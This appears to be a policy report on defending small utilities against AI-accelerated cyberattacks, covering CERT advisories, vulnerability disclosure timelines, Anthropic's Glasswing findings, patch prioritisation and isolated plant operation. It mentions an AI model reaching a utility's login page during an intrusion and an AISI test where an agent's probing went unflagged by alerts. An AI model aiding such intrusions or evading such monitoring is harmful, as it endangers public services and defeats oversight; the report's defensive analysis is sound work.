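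The advisory is still hard for a small utility to use. Its seven steps contain 34 separate tasks, from changing passwords to buying intrusion detection for industrial networks. Disconnecting controllers from the internet comes third, after a full inventory and patching, although it protects against more kinds of attack than any single patch and does not require a complete inventory first. The first page of a warning for a small waterworks might read:

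> Attackers are changing settings on Siemens S7 controllers that can be reached from the internet. If you have one, or do not know what you have, call the company that maintains your controls today. Ask whether anyone can reach the controller from outside the site. If so, have the connection removed by Friday, and arrange for someone to check the plant in person while remote access is off. Also ask whether the controller's program has changed without a work order. Then call us, whatever you find.

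The remaining tasks can go on later pages for operators with security staff. Telling operators to call gives the CERT a list of those that have acted, so it can chase the rest.

### Would the advice have blocked the known attacks?

Taking controllers off the internet would have blocked the route used against American water systems in July and French refrigeration in October. The Five Eyes agencies and Canada list reducing exposure first among their measures, and CERT-In schedules it for the first week. The immediate measures in CSA's advisory could have helped if the owner had treated a pump controller as an "administrative interface" and restricted who could connect to it. Its advice on cloud settings and software development environments would have made no difference.

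CSA's immediate measures fit the case of the Monterrey water utility, where a single password protected the gateway to the plant. CSA advised multi-factor authentication on gateways, and with it, guessing the password would not have been enough to get in. Separating the networks might have kept Claude from reaching the login page.

The ARTEX attackers tried to get from one organisation's systems into those of connected organisations. Limiting what one system can do in another, as CSA also advised, would have reduced the damage from any attempt that worked.

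Much of the advice specific to AI would not have stopped any of these attacks. CERT-In's blueprint lists 16 areas for governing an organisation's own AI systems, and Tan made such governance one of his five priorities for Singapore. Operators may well need it as they adopt AI agents, but if a small utility will read only one page from a CERT, that page should cover the controller. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, made a similar point in July when she traced many OT weaknesses to poor passwords and outdated software, according to GovInsider.

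### Why warnings fail

CERT-In's plan for the first week contains nine activities, including setting up a governance structure, assessing vulnerabilities and starting staff training. A bank can assign these to nine teams, but a waterworks with one technician has to choose among them and may start with the easiest. National agencies tend to produce long lists because they risk blame for leaving a measure out but not for including one.

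Some warnings never reach the operators that need them most. Canada's notification service and Britain's equivalent warn only organisations that have signed up, which are probably the ones already paying attention. *Five Eyes warning* (Lagonsin, 2026) quotes the chief executive of a British security firm, who said the danger lay with organisations that "assume they are too small or too obscure to matter". A CERT can reach organisations that haven't signed up by scanning for exposed controllers and phoning the owners. Many remote sites connect through mobile networks, so a scan may reveal only the telecoms company's address, and the CERT needs an agreement with that company to trace the customer. The CERT can also warn contractors directly, since one firm may maintain dozens of plants.

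A small utility can act on a warning only if it has someone to do the work. An interview with GCHQ in BCS's *Securing the age of AI* called the divide between organisations that can and cannot use AI for defence the biggest emerging risk. Singapore offers small firms the services of a shared security chief. A similar scheme for waterworks would probably achieve more than another advisory.

Officials also lose credibility when they raise alarm without evidence. The Five Eyes statement cites no test, incident or number to support its forecast of "months", so readers have to trust the signatories. In a speech that month, one signatory, the head of Britain's NCSC, gave a longer timescale for a more specific threat. His agency expects that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in old infrastructure technology at scale, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber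 Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. An operator deciding when to replace an old controller needs this forecast, because it concerns what attackers will do with AI models. It is compatible with the Five Eyes forecast, which concerns what the models can do.

Evidence also goes out of date or gets distorted. *Why cyber defenders need to be ready for frontier AI*, the NCSC's March post, reported that models did much worse on a complex industrial scenario than on other tests, though with early signs of progress. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security repeated this finding. AISI's May results on Cooling Tower soon made it out of date. In July Teo was reported as saying that amateur hackers had used AI against a Mexican water utility in May. That intrusion took place in January, and investigators have not identified the attacker. A CERT should date each piece of evidence in a warning and set a day to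 review it.

The most common failure may be that nobody checks whether operators acted on a warning. AA26-231A asks operators to report suspicious activity but not to confirm that they have disconnected anything. CSA did better in its letter to boards by committing to track their progress.

### Do binding rules only produce paperwork?

Critics of mandatory rules can point to Singapore's code. A company could train every director, record every review and earn the certificate while a forgotten modem still connected a pump controller to the internet. The staff who prepare the documents are often the ones who would otherwise have found the modem. Singapore also had a binding code in 2025, when UNC3886 broke into all four of its major telecoms companies.

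The telecoms case also supports the other side. Ministers say defenders contained that attack before it disrupted services or exposed sensitive customer data. The old code's mandatory controls covered only the designated systems, so one lesson was that the rules covered too little. The new code also involves more than documents. CSA can ask for exercise reports within 30 days and have its own detection systems installed, which gives it evidence that the company did not write. Minutes are also useful because they record who knew of a risk and chose not to pay for a repair.

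The voluntary approach has a poor record in the American water sector, where small systems do not have to assess their cyber risks. But this does not prove that mandatory rules work better, because the United States has many more small utilities than Singapore and attackers target it more. Nobody will know whether the new code works until its main duties have been in force for some time.

The objection is strongest against rules that an operator can satisfy with paperwork. A regulator can avoid much of the problem by requiring results that an outsider can observe, such as having no controller reachable from the internet. A scan can test that in minutes, and a small utility can comply without writing a policy. Board duties make more sense for large operators, whose directors control budgets big enough to replace old equipment. Small operators that are given new duties without money or technical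 help may just end up in violation.

### Measuring whether a warning worked

To check whether owners of exposed controllers act on a warning, the CERT can scan for the devices on the day it publishes and again 30 days later. Downloads and press coverage show only that people saw the warning. If the first scan finds 400 devices and 240 of them are still reachable in the second, owners have closed 40 percent. The CERT should track individual devices as well as the total, because newly exposed ones can hide the progress. A device may also seem to vanish when its address changes or its owner blocks the scanner, so staff should phone a sample of owners to confirm.

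Some of those owners would have disconnected their controllers anyway. A CERT that cannot phone everyone at once can first call the sites where an attack could endanger lives, then call the rest in random order to measure how much the calls help. Suppose it phones 200 of the remaining owners in the first two weeks and leaves the other 200 until later. If 60 percent of the first group have disconnected by then, against 35 percent of the second, the calls raised the disconnection rate by about 25 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 15 to 35. This costs nothing extra and helps show whether the next warning needs more callers or better wording.

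Other methods need their own measures:

- For any urgent warning, the share of intended operators who confirm within three days that they have received it, with small utilities counted separately.
- For a letter to boards, the share of serious gaps that the company has repaired after six months, checked on site at a sample of operators. A count of completed reviews would reward paperwork.
- For a code of practice, how quickly operators detect a human attack team in an exercise, before the duties begin and a year after.
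- For the CERT itself, the number of warnings it had to correct, and how many operators interrupted a service because of its advice.

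## Handling the growing number of software flaws that AI finds

AI models find software flaws much faster than people can check and repair them. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 new flaws for the year, about twice the total for 2025, and attackers had exploited about 1.4 percent of them. A national CERT can help most by passing stalled reports to someone who can act on them and by helping each operator pick out the few flaws that threaten its service.

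### From a model's report to an installed patch

Claude found a flaw in open62541, free software that lets industrial machines exchange data. Manufacturers build components like this into their products. A fix has to pass from the component's maintainers to each manufacturer, and then to the plants, before it protects any equipment.

Someone first has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, because some of a model's reports are mistaken. Anthropic (2026) uses six outside security firms, which reproduce each problem, judge its severity and write a report for the maintainer. The company also publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software.

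| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Answered by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patch released | 629 |
| Patch installed by users | Unknown |

The firms had reviewed only 17 percent of the candidates. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without that review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything.

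The next step is to remove duplicate reports. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) states that Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many flaws it had reported were duplicates of one another. Some maintainers had presumably investigated the same bug twice. Delays in reporting add to the problem, because other people find the flaws in the meantime. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

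The finder then has to reach a maintainer. Maintainers have not answered about 1,450 of Anthropic's reports. From January 2027, Anthropic aims to pass such cases to an external coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. National CERTs do this kind of coordination, and if one CERT received a tenth of the unanswered reports, it would have about 145 cases to follow up. Each CERT should decide now which cases it would take first, such as flaws in components that local utilities use.

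Maintainers can write a patch quickly once they start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, put the average for serious bugs at two weeks. But some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had assessed 25 of 34 reports by November. They rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Since October, the curl project has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more volunteers can help.

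Once a flaw is fixed, the next step is to publish the fix. Maintainers sometimes release a patch without an advisory or a CVE number. An attacker can still study the changed code, but an operator who watches only for CVE numbers will not know there is a patch to install. Installation is the last step and, in a plant, often the slowest.

### Shorter deadlines for makers

People who find software flaws set a deadline so that the software's makers can't ignore a report indefinitely. For years the usual deadline was 90 days. In November, Anthropic and Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown flaws, both decided to shorten it.

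| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline now | 90 days | 90 days |
| Next change | 60 days from 2 February 2027 | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others, from 1 January 2027 |
| Later change | 30 days from 3 January 2028 | None announced |
| Wait after a patch before giving full details | None | 30 days |
| Flaws under attack | Separate Google policy | 7 days |

The main reason both give is that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so keeping it secret for 90 days no longer keeps it from attackers. They disagree about whether to publish the flaw's details once a patch is out. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so withholding the details only creates "a false sense of secrecy". Anthropic withholds them to give users time to install the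 patch.

Project Zero has the better argument about skilled attackers, who will have the patch and a capable model. Anthropic's delay may still hold back less skilled attackers. But the delay also deprives defenders of details they could use to detect an attack, so a CERT should ask finders for those details in confidence before publication.

Neither timetable suits a plant that can install patches only during planned outages. If a treatment plant has an outage planned every six months, a patch released on a random day waits three months on average. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) makes an exception for flaws in software that is hard to update, including software in critical infrastructure, under which Anthropic will agree a timetable with the vendor. Project Zero has rarely granted exceptions.

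Makers also warned Project Zero that a very short deadline could push them to fix the flaws it reports before more serious ones, or to give up on meeting the deadline. Google is therefore shortening its limit in stages.

Anthropic has not yet published some high- and critical-severity flaws that are past its current 90-day limit. In November it gave the maintainers of the affected software another 30 days, after which it will publish the reports. A CERT should expect serious unpatched flaws to become public around the new year, and should have staff available to warn operators.

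### What 217 fixes show about Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organisations its strongest model, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a similar one. The project began with about 50 partners. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged it with another programme in October, creating three levels of access. According to Quartz (2026), partners have been free since May to share findings with regulators and others, so a CERT can ask its country's suppliers what they have found.

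Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of flaws it has reported, or plans to report, to open-source projects. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, analysed the ledger as it stood on 2 November. It listed 217 flaws as fixed and 4,866 more as reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*), so about 4 percent of the reported flaws were marked as fixed.

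The true share is higher. Anthropic's dashboard counts every flaw for which a maintainer has released a patch since the report, which gives 629 fixes, or 12 percent. Between early September and November, the dashboard's count rose by 208, from 421 to 629, while VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger.

Even the 12 percent figure is a poor guide to how many flaws maintainers will eventually fix. More than half of the 4,866 unfixed reports entered the ledger after early September, so many were probably still within their 90 days. The ledger also leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's partners fix in their own products. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), from a German IT news site, points out that outsiders can't measure those fixes. There may be many, since Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model.

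The ratio supports the complaint that reports are arriving faster than repairs. In late May, when Jack Cable put the share of reported flaws that had been fixed at 6 percent, about 1,400 were still open. By November the share fixed had doubled, but about 4,460 flaws were open. Over the last two months of that period, the ledger gained about 2,800 reported flaws while maintainers released 208 patches. At that pace, they would need more than three and a half years to clear the existing backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

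The danger from the backlog is harder to judge. Claude rated 91.5 percent of one set of flaws as critical or high severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. Attackers have exploited two of the 442 CVE-numbered flaws that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic. At this year's general exploitation rate, one would expect about six, but many of the 442 are recent and attackers may still use them. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a similar rate in July for AI-discovered flaws in general.

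Repairs seem to go faster when the finder checks each report carefully or owns the code. KIberblick, which runs a small AI search and verifies every flaw before reporting it, says that maintainers have fixed 80 percent of the 120 it reported. Companies that scanned their own code with another Anthropic product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source maintainers lack the staff that these companies have. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. A government could also pay to maintain the components its own utilities depend on, which would probably help those utilities more than paying for further searches.

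### Four ways to rank flaws, and what they miss

Operators can't treat every new flaw as urgent, so most rely on one or more of four public methods.

| Method | What it provides | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) | A severity score from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker reaches the flaw and what damage is possible | Whether anyone is attacking it, and what the machine does at a particular site |
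| Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) | A daily estimate of the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days | Flaws with no CVE number, and rare equipment that few sensors watch |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) | A list of flaws that attackers have already used | Attacks that nobody has reported or confirmed yet |
| Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) | A decision tree that leads to an action, such as "act now" or "keep watching" | Anything the operator does not know about its own systems |

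CVSS is the most widely used scoring system for flaws and the easiest to misuse. A flaw's severity affects how much harm it can do but, as Silvanovich points out, not how likely attackers are to find it. The published score is also normally the same for every owner, even though a flaw that scores 9.8 may be in a spare laptop and one that scores 6 may be in the gateway to a plant.

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* advises patching everything on the US government's KEV list immediately, then using EPSS to rank the rest. This order is reasonable for flaws that have been public for a while, but it works less well in the first hours after disclosure, when EPSS has little data and the flaw may not be on the KEV list yet.

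Attackers can exploit flaws weeks before CISA lists them, as happened with OpenEMR, free software for patient records. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that VulnCheck published a batch of CVE numbers for OpenEMR on 8 November, and that attackers were exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. VulnCheck detected the attacks through decoy copies of the software that it had set up in seven countries. Nearly four weeks later, VulnCheck's own KEV list included the OpenEMR flaws, but CISA's list had none of them. A clinic that waited for CISA would have left its records exposed throughout that time. A CERT should therefore watch several lists, and can run decoys of the software that its own hospitals and utilities use.

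It is unclear how fast attackers usually exploit published flaws. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that the median time from publication to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a far shorter time, using data from the security company Rapid7. The two figures can't describe the same set of flaws, because if 71 percent were exploited within a week, the median would also be within a week. Operators need to plan for fast exploitation because they won't know in advance which flaws attackers will exploit quickly.

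A decision tree works best for a flaw that is only an hour old, because most of its questions can be answered before any attacks are reported. CISA's June directive to federal agencies, BOD 26-04, uses four questions: whether attackers can reach the system from the internet, whether the flaw is on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) list, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and how much control they would gain. In the worst case, the agency must fix the flaw within three days and check whether an intruder is already inside. Only the KEV question depends on news of attacks. If a flaw is easy to automate and affects an internet-facing system, a CERT could tell operators to treat it as if it were already on the list.

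European teams should get earlier news of attacks through the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours to a designated national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Under the Act as adopted, these duties start on 11 September 2026 and most other requirements on 11 December 2027. The Commission has since proposed changes to EU digital reporting rules, so teams should check that these dates still apply.

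The reporting duty also covers products already on the market, which is important for controllers that run for 15 years. It doesn't cover flaws that researchers have found but nobody has exploited, so AI searches alone should not overwhelm the reporting system. A national team still needs someone on duty at weekends to read warnings.

### From 100,000 flaws to one utility's list

VulnCheck counted 100,222 flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Part of the growth comes from more organisations being able to issue CVE numbers, according to Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploitation.

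VulnCheck also listed 1,363 exploited flaws for the year, which gives the figure of about 1.4 percent. Zero Day Clock does not calculate this percentage, because a change in who issues CVE numbers affects the count of published flaws but not the count of exploited ones. The percentage also misses secret attacks, and attackers may yet use flaws published last month. It is still a useful rough guide to the size of the problem. If the share stays steady while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. Google has reported growth of almost 100 percent in exploitation, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

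About 1,400 of the 100,000 flaws, or one in 71, mattered to attackers, and nobody knew in January which ones they would be. If defenders picked 10,000 flaws at random and patched them everywhere, they would catch about 140 of the 1,400. If a good ranking method let them catch 80 percent with the same effort, they would catch 1,120, patching about nine flaws for each one that mattered, and still miss 280.

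A single utility has an easier task because it owns only a small part of the world's software. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends combining evidence of exploitation with exposure and the effect on the business. For a medium-sized waterworks, with invented but plausible numbers, that might look like this:

| Question | Flaws left | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
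| What did researchers publish this year? | 100,000 | Public catalogues |
| Do we own the product? | 900 | Asset inventory |
| Do we run an affected version? | 300 | Inventory with version numbers |
| Can an outsider reach it, directly or through one other machine? | 40 | Network plan and an outside scan |
| Could it interrupt treatment or pumping, or open a way to the controls? | 9 | Plant engineers |

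One technician and a contractor can deal with nine flaws. The other 291 can wait for routine updates unless one of them appears on a list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV). The last question has to cover routes to equipment as well as the equipment itself, because an intruder who takes over a remote-access gateway may reach the machines that pump water.

All of this depends on the inventory. A utility may not know that its controller contains open62541, so it should ask suppliers for a software bill of materials, a list of the components in each product. Many small waterworks use the same few controllers and the same contractors, so a CERT could answer the first three questions once for a common set of equipment and send the answers to all of them.

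Some of the worst weaknesses, such as a controller left open to the internet or a factory password that nobody changed, usually have no CVE number because the fault lies in how the owner set up the equipment. Exposed controllers let attackers disrupt American water systems in July. The growing number of AI findings makes a small utility less safe if its only technician spends the week sorting CVEs and leaves a controller exposed to the internet.

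### Protecting a plant that cannot install the patch

When a controller can't be patched until the next planned outage, or at all, the operator needs compensating measures, which make the flaw harder to reach or limit the harm. To choose them, the operator first works out how an attacker would reach the vulnerable function.

If a flaw is in a controller's built-in web page, the operator can turn the page off or, if staff need it, use a firewall to restrict access to one engineering workstation. Some industrial firewalls can also block the traffic that triggers a flaw, which engineers call virtual patching. The operator should then set an alert for unexpected changes to the controller's program and keep a tested copy of the correct program offline.

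These measures have drawbacks. A firewall rule may block a command that staff need in an emergency, so engineers have to test it with the plant in a safe state. A virtual patch may miss a slightly different version of the attack, and an AI model can produce variations easily. The protection also tends to weaken over time, for instance when a contractor opens a connection for one job and forgets to close it. Each measure therefore needs a named owner and a review date, preferably the next planned outage, when the operator can install the real patch.

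A CERT can make this easier by putting a second set of instructions in its advisories, for operators who can't patch. Makers could supply the details. Silvanovich says more of them are experimenting with temporary protections, such as switching off the faulty part of a program while they prepare a full fix.

### Fast patches and bad patches

Two accidents show the risk in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's advice to spend less time testing patches. In 2008 an engineer updated the software on one office computer at the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. When the computer restarted, it reset data on the control system, the safety system registered this as a drop in cooling water, and the reactor shut down for 48 hours. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines worldwide, disrupting hospitals, airlines and emergency call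 centres.

CrowdStrike's update carried the same risk as a hurried patch, although it didn't fix a vulnerability, because it reached almost everyone before anyone noticed the fault. The usual precaution is to install an update on a few machines and wait before installing it on the rest. Most offices can do that within a day, but a plant with one controller has nothing to test on unless it buys a spare or the supplier does the testing.

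An operator can roughly compare the risk of delaying a patch to test it with the risk of installing it untested. Let a be the chance that attackers exploit the flaw at this site during the time needed for testing, and A the damage if they do. Let b be the chance that the patch causes a failure that testing would have caught, and B the damage from that failure. Patching at once makes sense if aA is greater than bB.

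Take two machines at the same waterworks, with costs in days of disrupted service and illustrative probabilities for a two-week test:

| | Internet-facing remote-access gateway | Controller with no outside connection |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of attack during testing (a) | 5% | 0.1% |
| Cost of an attack (A) | 20 days | 20 days |
| Expected cost of waiting (aA) | 1 day | 0.02 days |
| Chance of a bad patch (b) | 2% | 2% |
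| Cost of a bad patch (B) | 0.5 days | 3 days |
| Expected cost of patching untested (bB) | 0.01 days | 0.06 days |

The waterworks should patch the gateway today and test the controller's patch before installing it. Patching the gateway today would still be the better choice if the chance of attack were 50 times lower than assumed. For the controller, patching at once would become the better choice if the chance of attack were a little over three times higher than assumed. It would also be better than testing first if the controller were on the internet, but disconnecting the controller would be quicker and would avoid the risk of a bad patch.

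The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore also puts internet-facing systems first. It suggests saving time by shortening approvals and testing patches in an isolated copy of the system. Shortening committee approvals is a better way to save days than cutting engineers' checks.

### Searching one's own systems with AI

Operators and CERTs can use AI to look for weaknesses in their own networks, including the configuration errors that CVE lists leave out. AISI tried this for two weeks on a copy of its cloud research platform, which matched the real one but held no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes three methods.

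Staff first had a model read the platform's source code. They also let an agent probe the platform by itself, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, and had a security expert guide a model and approve each action. Reading the source code took the least effort to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of the flaws were exaggerated or could not be exploited. Experienced engineers had to sort the reports, so this method took more human time than the others.

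Both methods that tested the running system found a serious error that the staff had missed, which let an ordinary user reach other people's work and data by combining five steps. One model found it for less than £150, and the whole project used less than £1,000 of model time. Every model the team tried found something worth fixing, so a CERT doesn't need access to a restricted model to begin.

The low price leaves out the engineers' salaries, which probably came to much more over the two weeks. AISI also has unusually skilled staff and designed the platform itself. A waterworks that runs the same search may get a list of alarming findings and have nobody who can tell which are real. A CERT could lend it an expert, or run the search for several utilities with similar equipment.

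The exercise also tested AISI's alarms. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' credentials. An operator that runs such a search should compare the agent's log with its own alerts, since a real intruder could repeat any step the alerts missed.

A utility can start by having a model read its firewall rules, lists of accounts, remote-access settings and a copy of the network plan. Reading these files can't stop a pump, but probing can send unexpected traffic that disrupts industrial controllers, so it should take place on a test system. The utility should also limit each search to the number of flaws it can repair. If its contractor can fix five problems a month, 200 unranked findings will mostly add to the backlog, and the list would be valuable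 to an attacker who stole it.

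## Keeping essential services running after a breach

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that AI-driven attacks may get past preventive controls and arrive faster than operators can install patches. It therefore wants operators of critical infrastructure to be ready to keep services running while an intruder is in their systems or their outside connections are cut. Braham, a Minnesota town of 1,700 people, had to keep its water supply going after a breach in July. Its staff isolated the hacked system, restored a backup and restarted the water plant in about 90 minutes while the water tower supplied residents, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

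### What a utility needs before it disconnects

Braham had a usable backup, enough stored water and people who could work the plant on site. A utility that wants to be sure of recovering needs six things:

- A list of vital functions. For a waterworks, these are pumping, disinfection, pressure and sewage removal, but not billing. The list should include customers who can't wait. Most hospitals can operate for only two to four hours without water, according to Corman (2026), in *Research-Driven Resilience*, testimony to Congress.
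- The connections that each function needs. Some are easy to miss. If control-room staff log in through a server on the office network, cutting off that network may lock them out of the plant.
- A tested way to cut every other connection, such as a labelled cable with printed instructions beside it.
- Manual operation, with hand controls, gauges on site and written procedures. Corman warns that some newer systems have no manual option.
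- Spare parts, including a replacement for each type of controller, stored near where staff would need it.
- Verified copies of controller programs, kept offline. Engineers should load each copy onto a spare controller to check that it works. They should also keep older copies, because an intruder may have altered the latest one.

### The CI Fortify guidance

Australia launched CI Fortify, a programme for keeping critical services running in a crisis, in October 2025. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, says operators should be able to run vital operational technology (OT) for three months without connecting to other networks, and to rebuild it completely if an attacker compromises it.

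CISA launched its own version in May 2026, asking operators to prepare to run on their own for "weeks to months". According to Cybersecurity Dive, it told them to assume that in a conflict the internet, telephones and suppliers would be unreliable and intruders would already have some access to the control network.

These long periods reflect fear of war more than of AI. US officials worry that China might sabotage infrastructure to keep the United States out of a conflict over Taiwan. But the Australian Signals Directorate's *New advice to help organisations isolate their vital OT and enabling systems* does list advanced AI among the factors making attackers more capable.

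On 28 July, two days after the attacks on American water systems began, Australia published detailed guidance with agencies from Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) sets out six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service.
2. Identify critical customers and set a target for supplying them, such as litres of water per day.
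3. Group systems by how vital and how exposed they are.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including suppliers' remote access, cloud services and mobile links.
5. Build points where staff can disconnect, and remove anything that would stop the plant from working alone.
6. Write a plan for cutting connections in stages, test it and keep a printed copy.

The fifth step is probably the most expensive. Full physical separation means the plant shares no switches, servers or other active equipment with the office, and nobody can control its backup generators from the office network. Testing also has to cover all the vital systems together, because disconnecting them one at a time may not reveal what they depend on.

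The guidance is not binding, but operators may find it hard to ignore after an incident, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience*. Australia wrote the guidance for large organisations and governments, so a national CERT would have to adapt it for a town waterworks.

### A worked example for a town of 20,000

The table is for an invented water utility with one treatment plant, two water towers, six pumping stations and eight operators, three of whom are certified to check disinfection. It adapts the five stages that the Australian Signals Directorate suggests for a fictional electricity company, and its triggers are illustrative.

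| Stage | What staff cut | Possible trigger | What stops working | How staff cope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Remote access from outside, including suppliers' | A warning about the utility's type of controller | Repairs from a distance | Engineers drive to the site |
| 2 | Access to the controls from office desks | A suspicious login on the office network | Managers' view of the control screens | Managers phone the control room |
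| 3 | All links between the office and the plant | An intruder in the office network | Automatic reports and cloud displays | Paper logs |
| 4 | Less important links to other utilities' controls | A breach at a connected utility | Automatic coordination of water flows | Scheduled phone calls |
| 5 | Everything else, including mobile links to towers and pumping stations | Signs of an intruder in the control network | The central view of tank levels, and remote pump control | Staff visit each site |

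A water utility can keep supplying water without its billing system. American Water, which serves more than 14 million people, disconnected its billing and customer portal after an attack in October 2024, according to Microsoft's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. But a long billing failure would leave a small utility short of cash for chemicals and overtime.

When a utility loses remote maintenance, a quick repair can be delayed until an engineer visits. In a widespread attack, many utilities will want the same engineers at once, so the maintenance contract should specify who gets priority.

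The effect of losing a cloud service depends on what the service does. Alpena Township in Michigan used one to monitor its wells, pumps and tanks. When attackers hit the supplier's platform in July, the township lost remote monitoring. Its operator had to reprogram controllers at several sites, but water and sewer service continued. Other customers, whose networks also controlled treatment, were worse affected, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack* (2026). A utility can limit this risk by keeping the control logic on site and using the cloud only for display.

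The fifth stage is the most demanding for staff. Suppose each shift needs a certified operator at the plant, a colleague to adjust chemical feeds and a driver to visit the other sites. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so three posts take 504, or 63 hours for each of the eight operators. The certified post alone would take 56 hours a week from each of the three people qualified to fill it. They might work these hours for a week or two, but not for three months.

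Stored water can make the schedule manageable. If the plant can treat a day's water in 16 hours, and the towers can supply the town overnight with a reserve for fires, the utility needs two shifts a day instead of three. The total falls to 336 hours a week, or 42 per operator, and each qualified person covers the certified post for about 37 hours. The utility could then continue for months if chemicals kept arriving and nobody fell ill for long.

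An operator also has to be able to reach its staff. BlackBerry, which sells crisis communication software, gives the illustrative example of a manager who cuts the network and loses the app that schedules shifts. The printed call list is 14 months old, and two of the numbers no longer work.

Most known cases of manual operation have been much shorter than three months. Minot, a North Dakota city of about 47,000, ran its water plant by hand for 16 hours, according to a report reposted on longform.social. Staff in Maple Plain, Minnesota, monitored the water system around the clock (City of Maple Plain, 2026), and the local emergency ended after two days. Braham was still running its plant by hand a week after the attack. A small utility should first prove that it can run alone for a week, because that would cover most incidents like these and expose many of the problems of a longer period.

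### Barriers that interrupt an attack earlier

A utility can block parts of an attack without disconnecting the whole plant.

Controlled remote access makes it harder for attackers to get in. The connection stays off until staff turn it on for a particular job. The remote user logs in with multi-factor authentication and works through an intermediate machine that records the session, and the connection closes when the job ends. Where sites depend on a mobile or telecoms network, the Australian Signals Directorate advises operators to treat that network as hostile and encrypt the traffic with a dedicated device, because the encryption built into industrial equipment is not enough.

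Segmentation interrupts an intruder's movement between machines by dividing the network into zones and letting through only the traffic each zone needs. Many organisations do this with virtual networks, which are cheap but share the same physical switches, so an intruder who gains control of the switches can remove the divisions. The Directorate therefore accepts virtual networks between the office and the plant only as an interim measure.

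A one-way gateway, or data diode, stops attackers from crossing from the office network to the plant. Its hardware lets data travel only outwards, so managers can still read the plant's data but nobody can send a command back through it. If the Monterrey water utility had put a diode between its plant and a copy of the readings, an attacker who guessed the password to the utility's gateway would have reached the readings but not the controls. But installing a diode takes expertise, because some software stops working if it gets no reply to its messages. A diode also doesn't block access through a forgotten modem on the plant side.

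Mechanical protection can limit the damage even when an attacker controls all the digital systems. An attacker who rapidly opens and closes valves can send a pressure wave through the pipes and burst a main. Corman recommends pressure arrestors, simple devices with no network connection that absorb such surges. They are an example of cyber-informed engineering, an approach developed at Idaho National Laboratory in which engineers assume an attacker will gain remote access and design the plant to prevent the worst consequences. Arrestors suit small utilities because water engineers already understand pressure and the devices don't need security staff to monitor them.

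### What isolation costs

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security also advises operators to check for patches daily, but isolated machines miss updates. Staff have to bring in urgent files on USB drives, which can carry malicious code. The machine that checks those drives may be out of date as well.

Isolation can also reduce what defenders see. If an outside company monitors the plant's alarms, cutting its connection shuts out the people most likely to notice an intruder. Someone on site then has to watch the network and check that it stays isolated, since a contractor might reconnect a cable to finish a job.

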